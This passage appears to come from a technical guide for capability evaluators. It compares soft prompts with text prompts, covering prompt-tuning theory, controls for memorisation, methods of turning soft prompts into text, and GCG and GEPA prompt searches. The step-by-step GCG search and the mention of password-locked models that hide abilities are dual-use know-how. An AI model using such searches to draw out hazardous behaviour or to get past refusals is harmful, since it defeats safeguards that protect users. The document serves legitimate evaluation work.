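The soft prompt here is a lookup table that holds all the answers, and the model's weights only have to find the entry for the user's token. Petrov and colleagues point out that real models don't work like this, because they are trained on text and never on reading tables out of vectors.

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, prove that a single transformer can be built that approximates any function whose output doesn't change too sharply with its input, given the right soft prompt. They round all inputs and outputs to a fine grid, which leaves a finite number of functions, and give each function its own prompt. They then build a transformer that applies whichever function the prompt selects. This transformer's weights already contain every function, so the soft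 prompt teaches nothing. The paper also proves that, for ordinary single-layer transformers, some datasets can't be memorized with a prompt of any length, and memorizing $n$ examples takes a number of trainable values that grows at least in proportion to $n$.

*Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) extended such results by showing that a single attention head, given a suitable prefix, can approximate any continuous function. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) cautions that the proof does not show that training would find these prefixes.

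More recently, Hsu and Lai (2026) showed in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights, rather than specially built ones, can approximate a wide class of functions if it gets the right soft prompt. They calculate the prompt's vectors directly, so that the layer imitates a classical statistical method that predicts by averaging known examples and giving nearby ones more weight. An untrained layer has no abilities to elicit, so everything specific to the task comes from the prompt.

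These proofs show that a soft prompt can in principle teach a model, but the experiments suggest that training a soft prompt rarely teaches a new procedure. Training can store content in a soft prompt, as the random strings show. Evaluators therefore have more reason to suspect teaching if a test rewards knowing particular facts than if it requires a long procedure that the training examples don't spell out.

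### Learning facts and recalling them

Keeping the test questions out of the training data does not rule out teaching. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, trained soft prompts to draw facts out of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. The test had 41 types of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a product's manufacturer. For each type, they trained on up to 1,000 facts that were not in the test. Soft prompts recovered 48.6% of the test facts, compared with 31.1% for prompts written by people and 42.2% for the best earlier automatic method, which searched for text prompts.

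But the training facts contained clues to the test facts. A word-counting classifier that used no language model got 24.6% of the test right after seeing only the training facts. For manufacturers it got 62%, because it could learn, for example, that a product with "Chevrolet" in its name probably comes from Chevrolet. Zhong and colleagues therefore classed a fact as "easy" if this classifier could predict it, or if a retrained BERT with random starting weights or embeddings could. Soft prompts beat the handwritten prompts by 34 percentage points on the easy facts and by 9 on the hard ones. The 9-point gain is better evidence of recall, although the hard facts may still contain clues that these models missed.

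Text prompts can pick up the same clues. For example, the earlier automatic method found a prompt for asking what position a person held, and with it BERT answered "bishop" for every person in the test. Evaluators who optimize text prompts on worked examples therefore have to run the same checks on those prompts.

### Nordby's measure of distance

Nordby defines the distance of a behaviour, counted in soft-prompt vectors, in two ways. Let $L(M,D,n)$ be the loss of model $M$ on task data $D$ with a trained soft prompt of $n$ vectors. For a target loss $T$, the *conditional distance* is the smallest number of vectors that reaches the target:

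$$C(M,D,T)=\min\{\,n : L(M,D,n)\le T\,\}.$$

Many tasks have no natural target, so Nordby mostly uses *conditional saturation*, the point at which another vector no longer helps by more than a small amount $\epsilon$:

$$S(M,D)=\min\{\,n : L(M,D,n)-L(M,D,n+1)\le\epsilon\,\}.$$

Nordby's paper prints the two losses in the opposite order, but the surrounding text makes the intended order clear. A behaviour that needs only one vector is close to what the model already does. If no number of vectors produces the behaviour, inputs alone may be unable to produce it.

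Nordby tested the idea on small Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion. The table gives some of the losses on data that the soft prompts were not trained on.

| Task | Model | No vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict text from the model's own training collection | Pythia 410M | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
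| Repeat one token | Pythia 70M | 19.1 | 1.81 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Repeat a nine-token string | Pythia 410M | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
| Predict the token eight steps ahead | Pythia 410M | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Predict web text after chat training | TinyLlama chat | 2.334 | 2.354 | 2.307 | 2.296 | 2.294 |
| Find a path through a grid | Pythia 410M | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
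| Predict chess moves | Pythia 70M | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.55 | 1.31 | 1.11 |

The first row is a check on the method. Pythia's original training had already optimized it to predict this text, and soft prompts did not improve its predictions, so there was no sign of hidden ability. About four soft-prompt vectors were enough to make even the smallest model repeat one token.

TinyLlama's chat version predicts ordinary web text slightly worse than the original model, and Nordby tried to undo that with a soft prompt. A soft prompt also improved the original, lowering its loss from 2.310 to 2.285, because the web text differed somewhat from its training data. The fair comparison is therefore between the two models when each has a soft prompt of 64 vectors. The chat version's loss then came within 0.01 of the original's, though it kept some of its chat habits.

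The chess results are harder to interpret. Nordby trained on games from November 2023 and tested on games from the following month. As in the grid task, a small trained network generated the vectors from extra information, here the players' ratings. The 70-million-parameter model's loss kept falling, to 1.01 with 256 vectors and 0.994 with 512, but was no lower with 1,024 (0.995). The typical probability it gave to the correct next token rose from about 5% to 37%. The 160-million-parameter model was still improving slightly at 1,024 vectors, where its loss was 0.910, but it had trouble producing valid moves, and many of its games turned into unrelated characters. Nordby concludes that the models probably have no significant hidden chess ability, and that the vectors used scattered mechanisms to improve surface features such as the way moves are written.

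The soft prompts could not have memorized the games. Kuratov and colleagues measured a capacity of 400 to 500 bits per vector in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. If capacity grows in proportion to the number of vectors, 1,024 vectors could hold about half a million bits, while the chess training used 28 million tokens. That is far too little to store the games but more than enough for the notation and some common patterns, which recur in next month's games. A falling loss on new data can therefore come from learning the format rather than from skill. This is clearer in the grid task, where one vector cut the 70-million-parameter model's loss from 4.00 to 1.15, but the moves the model wrote in Nordby's sample were in the right format and had little relation to the grid.

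### Controls for teaching

The evaluators should start by testing the soft prompt on held-out tasks. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge in language models, filtered its training questions so that no fact overlapped with the test. Given the clues that Zhong and colleagues found, it is safer to hold out whole kinds of task as well. If the soft prompt was trained on eight kinds of task and its advantage disappears on two others, it probably carried content or tricks specific to the eight. If the advantage remains, memorized answers can't explain it, but a better answer format still might. The evaluators should therefore count answers that work, such as legal chess moves, rather than rely on the loss.

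The next control is to train a soft prompt on a model of the same design with random weights. This model has no knowledge to recall, so any success must come from the prompt's training data. Zhong and colleagues found that soft prompts got some facts right on a randomly initialized BERT, mostly by producing the most common answer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that prefixes on a random GPT-2 did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

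Failure on the random model is weaker evidence. Hsu and Lai show that suitable vectors can exist for a random network even if training doesn't find them. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, text prompts found by automatic search got nothing right on the random BERT. On the real BERT, the same method found prompts that produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time for six types of fact, so the trained model was easier to teach than the random one. Randomizing only the embeddings makes training easier and gives a second estimate. A random model will almost certainly score zero on tasks with long written answers, whether or not the real soft prompt taught anything, so this control is most useful for short answers.

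Evaluators can shuffle the labels to test whether the correct answers in the training data mattered. They pair each training question with the answer to a different one, train a new soft prompt on these pairs, and test it on the real tasks. If the new prompt scores 60 and the original scored 70, the training answers can't have taught most of the skill, because they were wrong. The prompt probably supplied the format or stopped the model from refusing. On a multiple-choice test, the evaluators must first subtract the score the model would get by always choosing the most common answer. If the score falls back to 10, the result is ambiguous, because training on wrong answers may also have taught the model to answer wrongly.

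The same run also tests whether a soft prompt can memorize a training set of this size. If the prompt reproduces the shuffled answers, it can, so the original prompt's high score on its own training questions is not evidence of skill.

Next, the evaluators should vary the length of the soft prompt, for example 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 vectors. If most of the gain comes from the first vector or two, the ability was probably already easy to draw out. If performance keeps improving over hundreds of vectors, as Nordby's chess loss did, the prompt is more likely to be adding information with each vector. Neither pattern is proof, because one vector can hold many short answers and longer prompts need more training to converge.

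Varying the number of training examples adds a second measure. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to count the useful information that training takes from the data. For each new example, they record the loss before the model trains on it and subtract the final model's average loss on test data. The sum is the excess description length:

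$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell_i-L_{\text{test}}\big].$$

Suppose the loss starts one bit above its final level. If it falls to that level within ten examples, the excess adds up to at most about 10 bits. If it stays one bit too high for 1,000 examples before falling, the total is about 1,000 bits. Donoway and colleagues report that the excess per example falls steadily as the dataset grows when training elicits an ability, but rises at first when training teaches one. With shuffled labels, the total excess is close to zero. They advise scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, because learning the format causes rapid early improvement that can hide the rest. Their experiments retrained weights, so these patterns may differ for soft prompts.

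In the last control, the evaluators paste the soft prompt's training data into an ordinary text prompt as worked examples. If the examples don't all fit, the evaluators should try several selections and report the best one's score on fresh tasks. A score near 70 shows that someone who has the examples can reach the behaviour by typing. A score that stays near 10 doesn't show that the soft prompt drew out an ability that text can't reach, because thousands of training steps may extract more from the examples than reading them once does.

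Suppose the pasted examples raise the text score from 10 to 40. The soft prompt's lead then falls from 60 points to 30 for users who have similar examples. For users without them, it stays at 60 unless someone finds a better text prompt or shares the examples.

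## Turning a soft prompt into text

The evaluators already have a soft prompt that works, so they can look for a better text prompt by converting it to text. Discretization is any procedure that tries to turn a soft prompt into a text prompt with the same effect.

Discretization methods differ in how much of the soft prompt's gain survives. Let $s(P)$ be the score with the soft prompt, $s(u)$ the score with the text version, and $b$ a baseline, such as the score with no prompt at all. Retention is

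$$R=\frac{s(u)-b}{s(P)-b}.$$

Suppose the website's model completes 4 of 100 tasks with no prompt, 70 with the soft prompt and 26 with the text version. The soft prompt adds 66 tasks and the text version adds 22, so retention is 22/66, or 33%. Dividing 26 by 70 gives a similar figure, 37%, but the two measures differ more when guessing alone scores high. On a yes-or-no test where guessing scores 50%, a text prompt that scores 55% has 61% of the score of a soft prompt that scores 90%, but only an eighth of its gain over guessing.

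### Nearest-token projection

The crudest method replaces each soft-prompt vector with the vocabulary token whose embedding is closest. If $P_i$ is the $i$-th vector and $e_v$ the embedding of token $v$, the projected token is

$$\hat v_i=\arg\min_{v\in\mathcal V}\ \lVert P_i-e_v\rVert .$$

Finding the token embedding nearest to each soft prompt vector takes very little computation. Twenty vectors and Llama 3's vocabulary give about 2.6 million pairs to compare. Some researchers instead pick the token whose embedding $e_v$ has the largest dot product with the vector $P_i$. Because $\lVert P_i-e_v\rVert^2=\lVert P_i\rVert^2-2P_i\cdot e_v+\lVert e_v\rVert^2$, the two rules agree if all token embeddings have the same length. Otherwise the dot product favours tokens with long embeddings.

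Projecting a soft prompt onto real tokens usually produces gibberish. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, trained soft prompts that helped a small T5 model answer yes-or-no questions about a passage. The projections were mostly Romanian words with "yes" scattered among them. The researchers report that projected text loses the soft prompt's entire gain. They suggest two reasons: token embeddings are sparse in the large embedding space, so projection moves each vector a long way, and the model saw only real tokens during its original training, so it never learned to behave smoothly in the space between them.

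Distance can't be the whole explanation, because projection also misleads when the vectors lie very close to real tokens. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, set out to train soft prompts that solve one task while projecting to a text about something else. They chose 62 target texts: 32 instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text collection. For each target text $u$, they started from its embeddings and added a penalty to the usual training loss $L$:

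$$L(P)+\gamma\,\frac{\lVert P-E(u)\rVert^2}{p},$$

where $p$ is the number of vectors and $\gamma$, usually 0.01, sets the strength of the pull towards the target. They did this for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, and repeated each run with three random seeds. For comparison, they trained soft prompts of the same length without the penalty.

| Task | Accuracy without penalty (%) | Accuracy with penalty (%) | Word overlap between projection and target (%) |
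|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two ratings (SST-2) | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five ratings (SST-5) | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics (AGNews) | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective text (Subj) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of answer a question calls for (TREC) | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

One soft prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy but projected, word for word, to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated film reviews about as well as an ordinary soft prompt but projected to a line of computer code. Making a soft prompt project to an unrelated text worked poorly with four vectors, where the overlap with that text stayed below 60%, but well with fourteen or more. Larger models also lost less accuracy. On film reviews with two possible ratings, the relative loss fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, which has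 1.5 billion parameters.

Khashabi and colleagues explain this with the geometry of projection. Projection maps each vector to its nearest token, so a whole region of vectors around a token projects to that same token. Because the vectors enter the network before its first layer, all the later layers can amplify a small shift within a region into a large change of behaviour, but projection discards that shift.

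These soft prompts are artificial, since the penalty pulled them towards the chosen text. They show that misleading projections exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them. Because they exist, an evaluator can't infer anything from the wording of a projection. A sensible projection is no better evidence than a senseless one. When Khashabi and colleagues used correct definitions of the tasks as targets, the soft prompts lost about as much accuracy (1.6% on average) as with irrelevant targets.

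If a projected prompt fails when the evaluators run it, the failure rules out only that one string. Nothing in the procedure makes the string likely to work, because projection picks each token by its distance to a vector, without testing what the tokens do together.

### Projecting during training

An obvious repair is to penalize soft prompts that project to unreadable text. Khashabi and colleagues point out that this can backfire, because training may find vectors that solve the task and project to a fluent sentence about something else. The task loss has to come from the tokens themselves. PEZ, an algorithm from 2023, does this by keeping a soft prompt as a working copy:

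1. Replace each vector of the working copy with the embedding of its nearest token.
2. Run the model on these tokens, and compute the loss and its gradient there.
3. Apply the gradient to the working copy, not to the tokens.
4. Repeat, and at the end output the nearest tokens.

In symbols, with step size $\alpha$,

$$P^{(t+1)}=P^{(t)}-\alpha\,\nabla L\big(\mathrm{Proj}(P^{(t)})\big).$$

The algorithm keeps a working copy because one step is usually too small to move a vector out of its token's region. If it overwrote the vectors with tokens after each step, it would undo most of its progress. In the working copy, small steps add up until a vector crosses into another token's region.

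Patel and colleagues tried PEZ on the yes-or-no questions. The best of five soft prompts reached 62% accuracy, while PEZ reached only 38%, the same as with no prompt. They concluded that PEZ had failed to converge. The comparison is less informative than it looks because the two scores add up to 100%, as would the scores of a model that always answers "no" and one that always answers "yes". The soft prompt may only have switched the model from one answer to the other.

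FluentPrompt did better. Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, overwrote the vectors with tokens at every step but took large steps and added random noise $z$, which shrank as training went on:

$$P\leftarrow\mathrm{Proj}\Big[P-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal E(P)+\sqrt{2\eta\beta}\;z\Big].$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\beta$ the amount of noise. The quantity $\mathcal E$ combines the task loss with a fluency term, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives to the prompt as a piece of text. With five tokens and GPT-2 Large, the method produced these results:

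| Task | No prompt (%) | Same search without noise or fluency term (%) | FluentPrompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two ratings | 66.5 | 87.6 | 87.5 |
| Product reviews | 75.8 | 82.2 | 83.1 |
| News topics | 49.7 | 69.3 | 71.1 |

The best film-review prompt was a fragment about Stanley Kubrick and *The Shining*. Without the fluency term, the search found strings that worked just as well, such as "Compl disgusting" followed by stray symbols.

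Khashabi and colleagues used the same model and two of the same datasets, so their soft prompts give a rough estimate of how much of the gain text retains. FluentPrompt kept 21 of 26 points on film reviews (81%) and 21 of 38 on news topics (56%). In further runs by Shi and colleagues, the best text prompts reached 90.2% and 82.6%, which raises the estimates to 92% and 86%. These estimates are approximate because the two teams used different prompt lengths and may have worded the questions differently, but they are all far above zero. On film reviews, a soft prompt for GPT-2 Large can project to computer code even though five ordinary tokens recover most of its gain, so a meaningless projection doesn't rule out an effective text prompt.

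Those tasks were easy ones for a text prompt. Shi and colleagues found that the prompts that worked tended to mention the right subject and to reduce the model's bias towards some answer words. A film-review prompt containing "disappointing", for instance, may offset a tendency to predict the positive label. A few tokens can correct a bias like that, but they are much less likely to be able to guide a model through a long hazardous task. Shi and colleagues also left out a harder reasoning task because soft prompts barely beat guessing on it.

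Optimizing for readable text can reduce a prompt's accuracy. Patel and colleagues took RLPrompt, which trains a small network to write prompts and rewards it for their accuracy, and added a penalty for text to which a larger GPT-2 model assigned low probability. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 81% to 71% with five-token prompts and from 78% to 69% with fifteen-token prompts. The prompts were still unreadable. One consisted only of the words "Site", "Manager" and "State", each repeated several times. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, found that a lightly weighted fluency term improved accuracy on all three of their tasks, after choosing the weight from five candidates. The results may differ because the two studies used different models and search methods. A text-only user can paste gibberish as easily as a sentence, so it makes sense for an evaluator to run the search both with and without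 the penalty and keep whichever prompt scores best.

### Asking the model what the soft prompt means

Projection translates vector by vector and can't return more tokens than the soft prompt has vectors. A verbalization, which is a natural-language description of what a soft prompt does, produced by a model, avoids both restrictions. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, introduced a method called InSPEcT that gets such a description from the model the soft prompt was made for:

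1. Run the model on the soft prompt and save its internal states at some layer.
2. Write a second input that lists a few unrelated tasks, each with a description and its possible answers, and ends with a row of placeholder letters, one for each soft-prompt vector.
3. Run the model on the second input, but at a chosen layer overwrite the states of the placeholders with the saved states.
4. Let the model continue the text. If it treats the inserted states as one more task in the list, it writes a description of that task.

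The team tested this on three Llama models, with 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using soft prompts of 7 to 56 vectors. One description for film reviews read "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The best descriptions named every possible answer and closely matched reference descriptions of the task. Quality tended to rise with the soft prompt's accuracy and length. When the team left out the list of tasks, the output was messier but the model still named relevant answers, so the information did not come from the list.

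An accurate description can still be a bad prompt. Ramati and colleagues did not design InSPEcT to produce replacements for soft prompts, but they tried a few descriptions in that role:

| Task | Soft prompt (%) | Description as text prompt (%) | Score by guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95 | 8.4 | 25 |
| Film reviews | 90 | 75 | 50 |
| Subjective or objective text | 96 | 62 | 50 |

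If guessing is the baseline and the answers are evenly balanced, retention is about 63% on film reviews, 26% on subjectivity and negative on news topics. The news score, 8.4% on a four-way choice, is too low for a model that merely doesn't know the topic. The description was a list of five topics, one of which wasn't a possible answer, and contained no instruction. The model probably replied in a form that the scoring didn't accept. Ramati and colleagues likewise note that descriptions don't necessarily lead the model to produce explicit answer labels. Before recording such a failure, an evaluator should add an instruction such as "Reply with one of these four words".

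InSPEcT also doesn't specify which pair of layers to use. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 possible pairs, and trying them all takes about 25 minutes per task on an A100 data-centre chip. Researchers have picked the pair whose output best matches a known description, but evaluators can't do this when the description is unknown. They can instead rank the outputs by how well each one performs as a prompt, though this takes many more test runs.

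A description that fails as a prompt can still help show whether the soft prompt taught the model something. Ramati and colleagues trained ten soft prompts to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset in which certain words predict the answer. They then had the model name the features it used. When its output contained those words, its predictions also leaned towards the answers associated with them. An evaluator who sees such words has reason to suspect that the soft prompt exploits a shortcut in its training data.

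### The plug-in test

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) judged descriptions by how well they performed. They added one new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and trained only that word's embedding. The training requests ended in "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap, and the replies showed a trait such as flattery or extreme brevity. The trained embedding is in effect a single-vector soft prompt inside an ordinary sentence.

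The team then asked Gemma twelve questions about the new word, such as what answers of this kind are like. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the replies with those Gemma gave without the new word and condensed them into one instruction. In the plug-in test, the team replaced the new word with this instruction and measured how much of the trait remained. They also had Gemma list synonyms for the word and tested those one at a time.

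The first three columns of figures below show how far each version moved Gemma from its normal behaviour (0%) towards the training examples (100%). A version can score above 100% if it overshoots the examples. The last column shows retention, which is the description's result divided by the learned word's result.

| Trait | Learned word | Description | Best synonym | Retention of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
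| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% | 108% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% | 105% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% | 100% |
| Overuse of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% | 31% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% | 97% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% | 80% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% | 123% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% | 90% |

The 90% in the last row is the ratio of the two averages. That is high, but the test favoured text because the traits are easy to put into words and the training replies came from a language model that had been plainly instructed to show them. The researchers therefore knew in advance that they could ask for the behaviour in a short text. Evaluators who have trained a soft prompt on a hazardous skill don't know whether the same is true of that skill.

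Gemini, the stronger model, may also have seen the trait itself. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemma overused the word "like" when answering questions about it, and that Gemini copied the habit from those answers without Gemma having described it. This matters only to someone who wants to know whether a model can explain its own soft prompts, not to an evaluator looking for text that works.

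Some of the text that worked would have looked like a mistake, such as "lack", a synonym for a word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4. Evaluators therefore have to test odd-looking candidates before discarding them.

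Hewitt and colleagues also tested a trait with no ready description, which is that Gemini gives the reply a higher probability than it gives a reference reply. With a learned word for this trait, 67% of Gemma's replies had it, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt. When the trait was shortness, the examples did better, at 92% compared with 74% for the learned word. The team reports no plug-in test for the Gemini trait, so it is unclear whether a description could have matched the learned word's 67%.

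### Training a translator

A model can also learn from examples to translate soft prompts into text. In 2026 a research team trained such a translator on Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of tasks with human-written instructions. For each of 539 tasks, they trained a soft prompt for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and paired it with the task's instruction and ten paraphrases. They then trained an adapted copy of the same Llama model to take the soft prompt's vectors as input and write the instruction. All of this took about three days on one A100.

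In the test, the translator wrote ten versions for each of 96 other tasks. The team picked the one that did best on the task's training examples, and the original Llama model then used it as a prompt on new questions. Many translations got the task partly right. For a task about whether one sentence could be the cause of another, the translator produced the correct labels, "plausible" and "not plausible", but described the task as checking explanations of plot holes. About 84% of the translations did at least as well as a generic prompt containing only a request for the best prediction of the output, and 25% did at least as well as the human-written instruction.

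The team scored replies with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of a reply's word sequence also appears, in the same order, in the correct answer. Soft prompts averaged 0.70 and translations 0.22, and the team reports from this that the translations keep 32% of the soft prompts' performance. That figure is a plain ratio with no baseline subtracted. InSPEcT's descriptions were the next best at 13%, or about 0.09, so the generic prompt can't have scored much more than that. With a baseline of 0.09, retention is

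$$R=\frac{0.22-0.09}{0.70-0.09}\approx 21\%.$$

If the generic prompt scored lower, retention lies somewhere between 21% and 31%.

Most of the loss has little to do with translation. On the 539 training tasks, the human-written instructions averaged only 0.236, and a random paraphrase of each averaged 0.269. The next table treats these scores as if they came from the test tasks, where the human-written instructions also scored slightly higher than the translations.

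| Prompt | Score | Share of the soft prompts' score | Retention with a baseline of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, best of ten | 0.22 | 31% | 21% |
| Human-written instruction | 0.236 | 34% | 24% |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.269 | 38% | 29% |
| Soft prompt | 0.70 | 100% | 100% |

The drop from soft prompt to translation is 0.48. With a correct instruction written by a person, the drop is 0.43 to 0.46, so about nine-tenths or more of the loss would also affect a user who knew what the task was. The translator was trained to imitate such instructions, so it does nearly as well as its training allows. These instructions describe the task but give little guidance on how to solve it.

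The scoring probably accounts for part of the remaining gap. If the correct answer is "A" and the model replies "The answer is A", ROUGE-L in its usual form gives the reply only 0.4, because just one of its four words matches. A soft prompt trained on hundreds of examples gets the model to output only the letter. A text prompt could do the same with a stricter instruction about answer format or a few worked examples, but the team's comparison included neither, so it can't show how much of the gap is due to format.

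Unlike soft prompts, translations work on other models. When the team gave them to GPT-4o mini, a closed model from OpenAI, they scored higher than on Llama, while InSPEcT's descriptions scored lower than the generic prompt. The translator itself works for only one model. For a different model, someone would have to train hundreds of new soft prompts and a new translator, which is far more expensive for a frontier model than for one with 8 billion parameters.

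A badly translated soft prompt may still work well, and words may still be able to describe its effect. The team also trained a second translator, on soft prompts that sorted sentences under five related words. It recovered all five words from a soft prompt that sorted with 41% accuracy. From one that sorted with 93% accuracy, it recovered "braille" and "sonar", missed "gps", "lidar" and "radar", and added "google". Ramati and colleagues had found that more accurate soft prompts yield better descriptions, but that tendency doesn't hold for every method.

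The comparison with human-written instructions is worth copying. In the chat website example, the soft prompt completes 70 tasks and its text version completes 26. The evaluators could also test the clearest instruction that a specialist who knows the tasks can write. If that instruction completes 60 tasks, the conversion was poor, and text can do far more than the converted prompt did. If it completes 28, a better translation of the same kind would gain little. In that case, the evaluators should add strict rules about the form of the answer, then worked examples from the soft prompt's training data, and measure how much of the 42-task difference each addition removes.

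## Searching for a text prompt directly and measuring the remaining gap

If a model completes 26 of 100 tasks with a soft prompt translated into text, text-only users may still be able to get it to complete many more. They have no reason to start from the soft prompt, and an unrelated text prompt may work better. Evaluators therefore need the best text prompt they can find by any means, including having a specialist write one, searching automatically, or filling the prompt mostly with examples. The soft-to-text gap is the score of the best soft prompt found minus that of the best text prompt found on the same tasks.

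Both scores depend on how well someone searched. Let $s_S$ and $s_T$ be the highest scores that any soft prompt and any text prompt could reach, and let $P$ and $u$ be the prompts that the evaluators actually found. Then

$$s(P)-s(u)=(s_S-s_T)+\big(s_T-s(u)\big)-\big(s_S-s(P)\big).$$

The first bracket on the right is the true gap. The second is the shortfall of the text search, which makes the measured gap too large. The last is the shortfall of the soft-prompt training, which makes it too small. Evaluators who run only one weak text search could easily mistake the second bracket for a limit of text prompts.

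Both prompts should get the same worked examples and the same number of model calls per task. The evaluators should choose each prompt on one set of tasks and score it on another, because the best of several hundred prompts on any one set scores well there partly by luck.

### Replacing tokens with the help of gradients

Since there is no small step from one token to the next, a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zurich, describes the procedure:

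1. Start with any string, such as a row of x's, and compute the gradient of the loss at each position.
2. For each position, estimate how the loss would change with a different token there, and shortlist the tokens with the best estimates.
3. Make several hundred copies of the string. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with one from the shortlist.
4. Run the model on every copy, keep the one with the lowest actual loss, and repeat.

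If the current token has embedding $e_i$, the estimated change from switching to token $v$ is $(e_v-e_i)\cdot\nabla_{e_i}L$. This estimate is accurate only for very small changes to the embedding, so the last step runs the model on each candidate. Akar used strings of 20 tokens and a shortlist of 256 tokens for each position, which allow 5,120 replacements at each step. The search tried 512 of them per step for 250 steps, or 128,000 candidates for one finished string. Because each step changes a single token, the search can get stuck on a string that would improve only if several tokens changed together.

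GCG needs gradients, but a text-only user can still paste the finished string.

### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced a search that works without gradients. A language model looks at what went wrong and edits the prompt, much as a person would:

1. Start a pool with one simple prompt and score it on a set of validation tasks.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a few training tasks.
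3. Give a language model the prompt, the replies, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages, and ask for a better prompt.
4. Try the new prompt on the same few tasks. If it beats the old one, score it on the validation tasks and add it to the pool.
5. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the best average validation score.

In the second step, GEPA picks a prompt at random from those that hold the top score on at least one validation task, after removing any that another prompt beats overall. In a comparison on four tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points with this rule. The same procedure gained only 6.1 points when it always edited the best prompt so far, and 5.1 when it kept the top four.

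Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. Across six tasks, Qwen3-8B averaged 45.2 with simple prompts, 48.9 after GRPO and 54.9 with GEPA's prompts. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts (scored runs of the system) per task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. GRPO scored higher than GEPA only on competition mathematics, by 38 to 32.

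GEPA also works on closed models. It raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts optimized on Qwen3-8B and reused unchanged raised it to 62.0, so someone can run the search on a public model and use the result on a closed one. The search needs a way to score replies, which evaluators have if their test comes with an answer key, but a user who can't tell whether an answer about a hazardous procedure is right does not.

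A prompt written from feedback can also supply knowledge the model lacks. In one experiment, Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write code for an unfamiliar AMD chip, and the feedback included passages from technical manuals that dealt with the errors. One prompt from this search raised the average use of the chip's vector hardware from 4.25% to 26.85%. Some of that gain probably came from the manuals. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) exclude prompts that effectively supply the ability. They consider it reasonable elicitation to ask a model to imitate a professional translator, but not to paste in a French–English dictionary. The evaluators should therefore check whether the winning prompt contains specialist knowledge. If it does, the score applies to users who have that knowledge or obtain the prompt.

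Even a good optimizer can miss better prompts. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) adapted GEPA to write the opening words of a model's replies to math problems, with a budget of 5,000 rollouts. GEPA found explicit instructions to reason, 9 tokens long for one model and 64 for the other. A different search, which looked for token cues without seeing the correct answers, found openings that scored higher. The comparison used only one GEPA run per model, so more runs might have closed the difference. But an evaluator who stopped after that one run would have underestimated the score that text prompts can reach.

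### Filling the context with examples

A user can also paste in worked examples. If each takes 500 tokens, a service that accepts 200,000 tokens has room for about 400 of them. The weights stay the same, but the model can pick up the form of the answers, and sometimes the method, from the examples. The user then searches over which examples to include, how many, and in what order.

More examples don't reliably help. Agrawal and colleagues tested two versions of MIPROv2, an earlier optimizer, on GPT-4.1 Mini. It averaged 57.1 when it could change only the instructions and 58.7 when it could also add examples, while GEPA's instructions reached 65.2 without examples. In *DetPO*, Gare, Peri and colleagues (2026) report that for finding objects in pictures, prompts with examples often did worse than prompts that only named the objects. It therefore makes sense to try several numbers of examples,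 including none, with the best instruction from the other searches.

### Making a model answer in German

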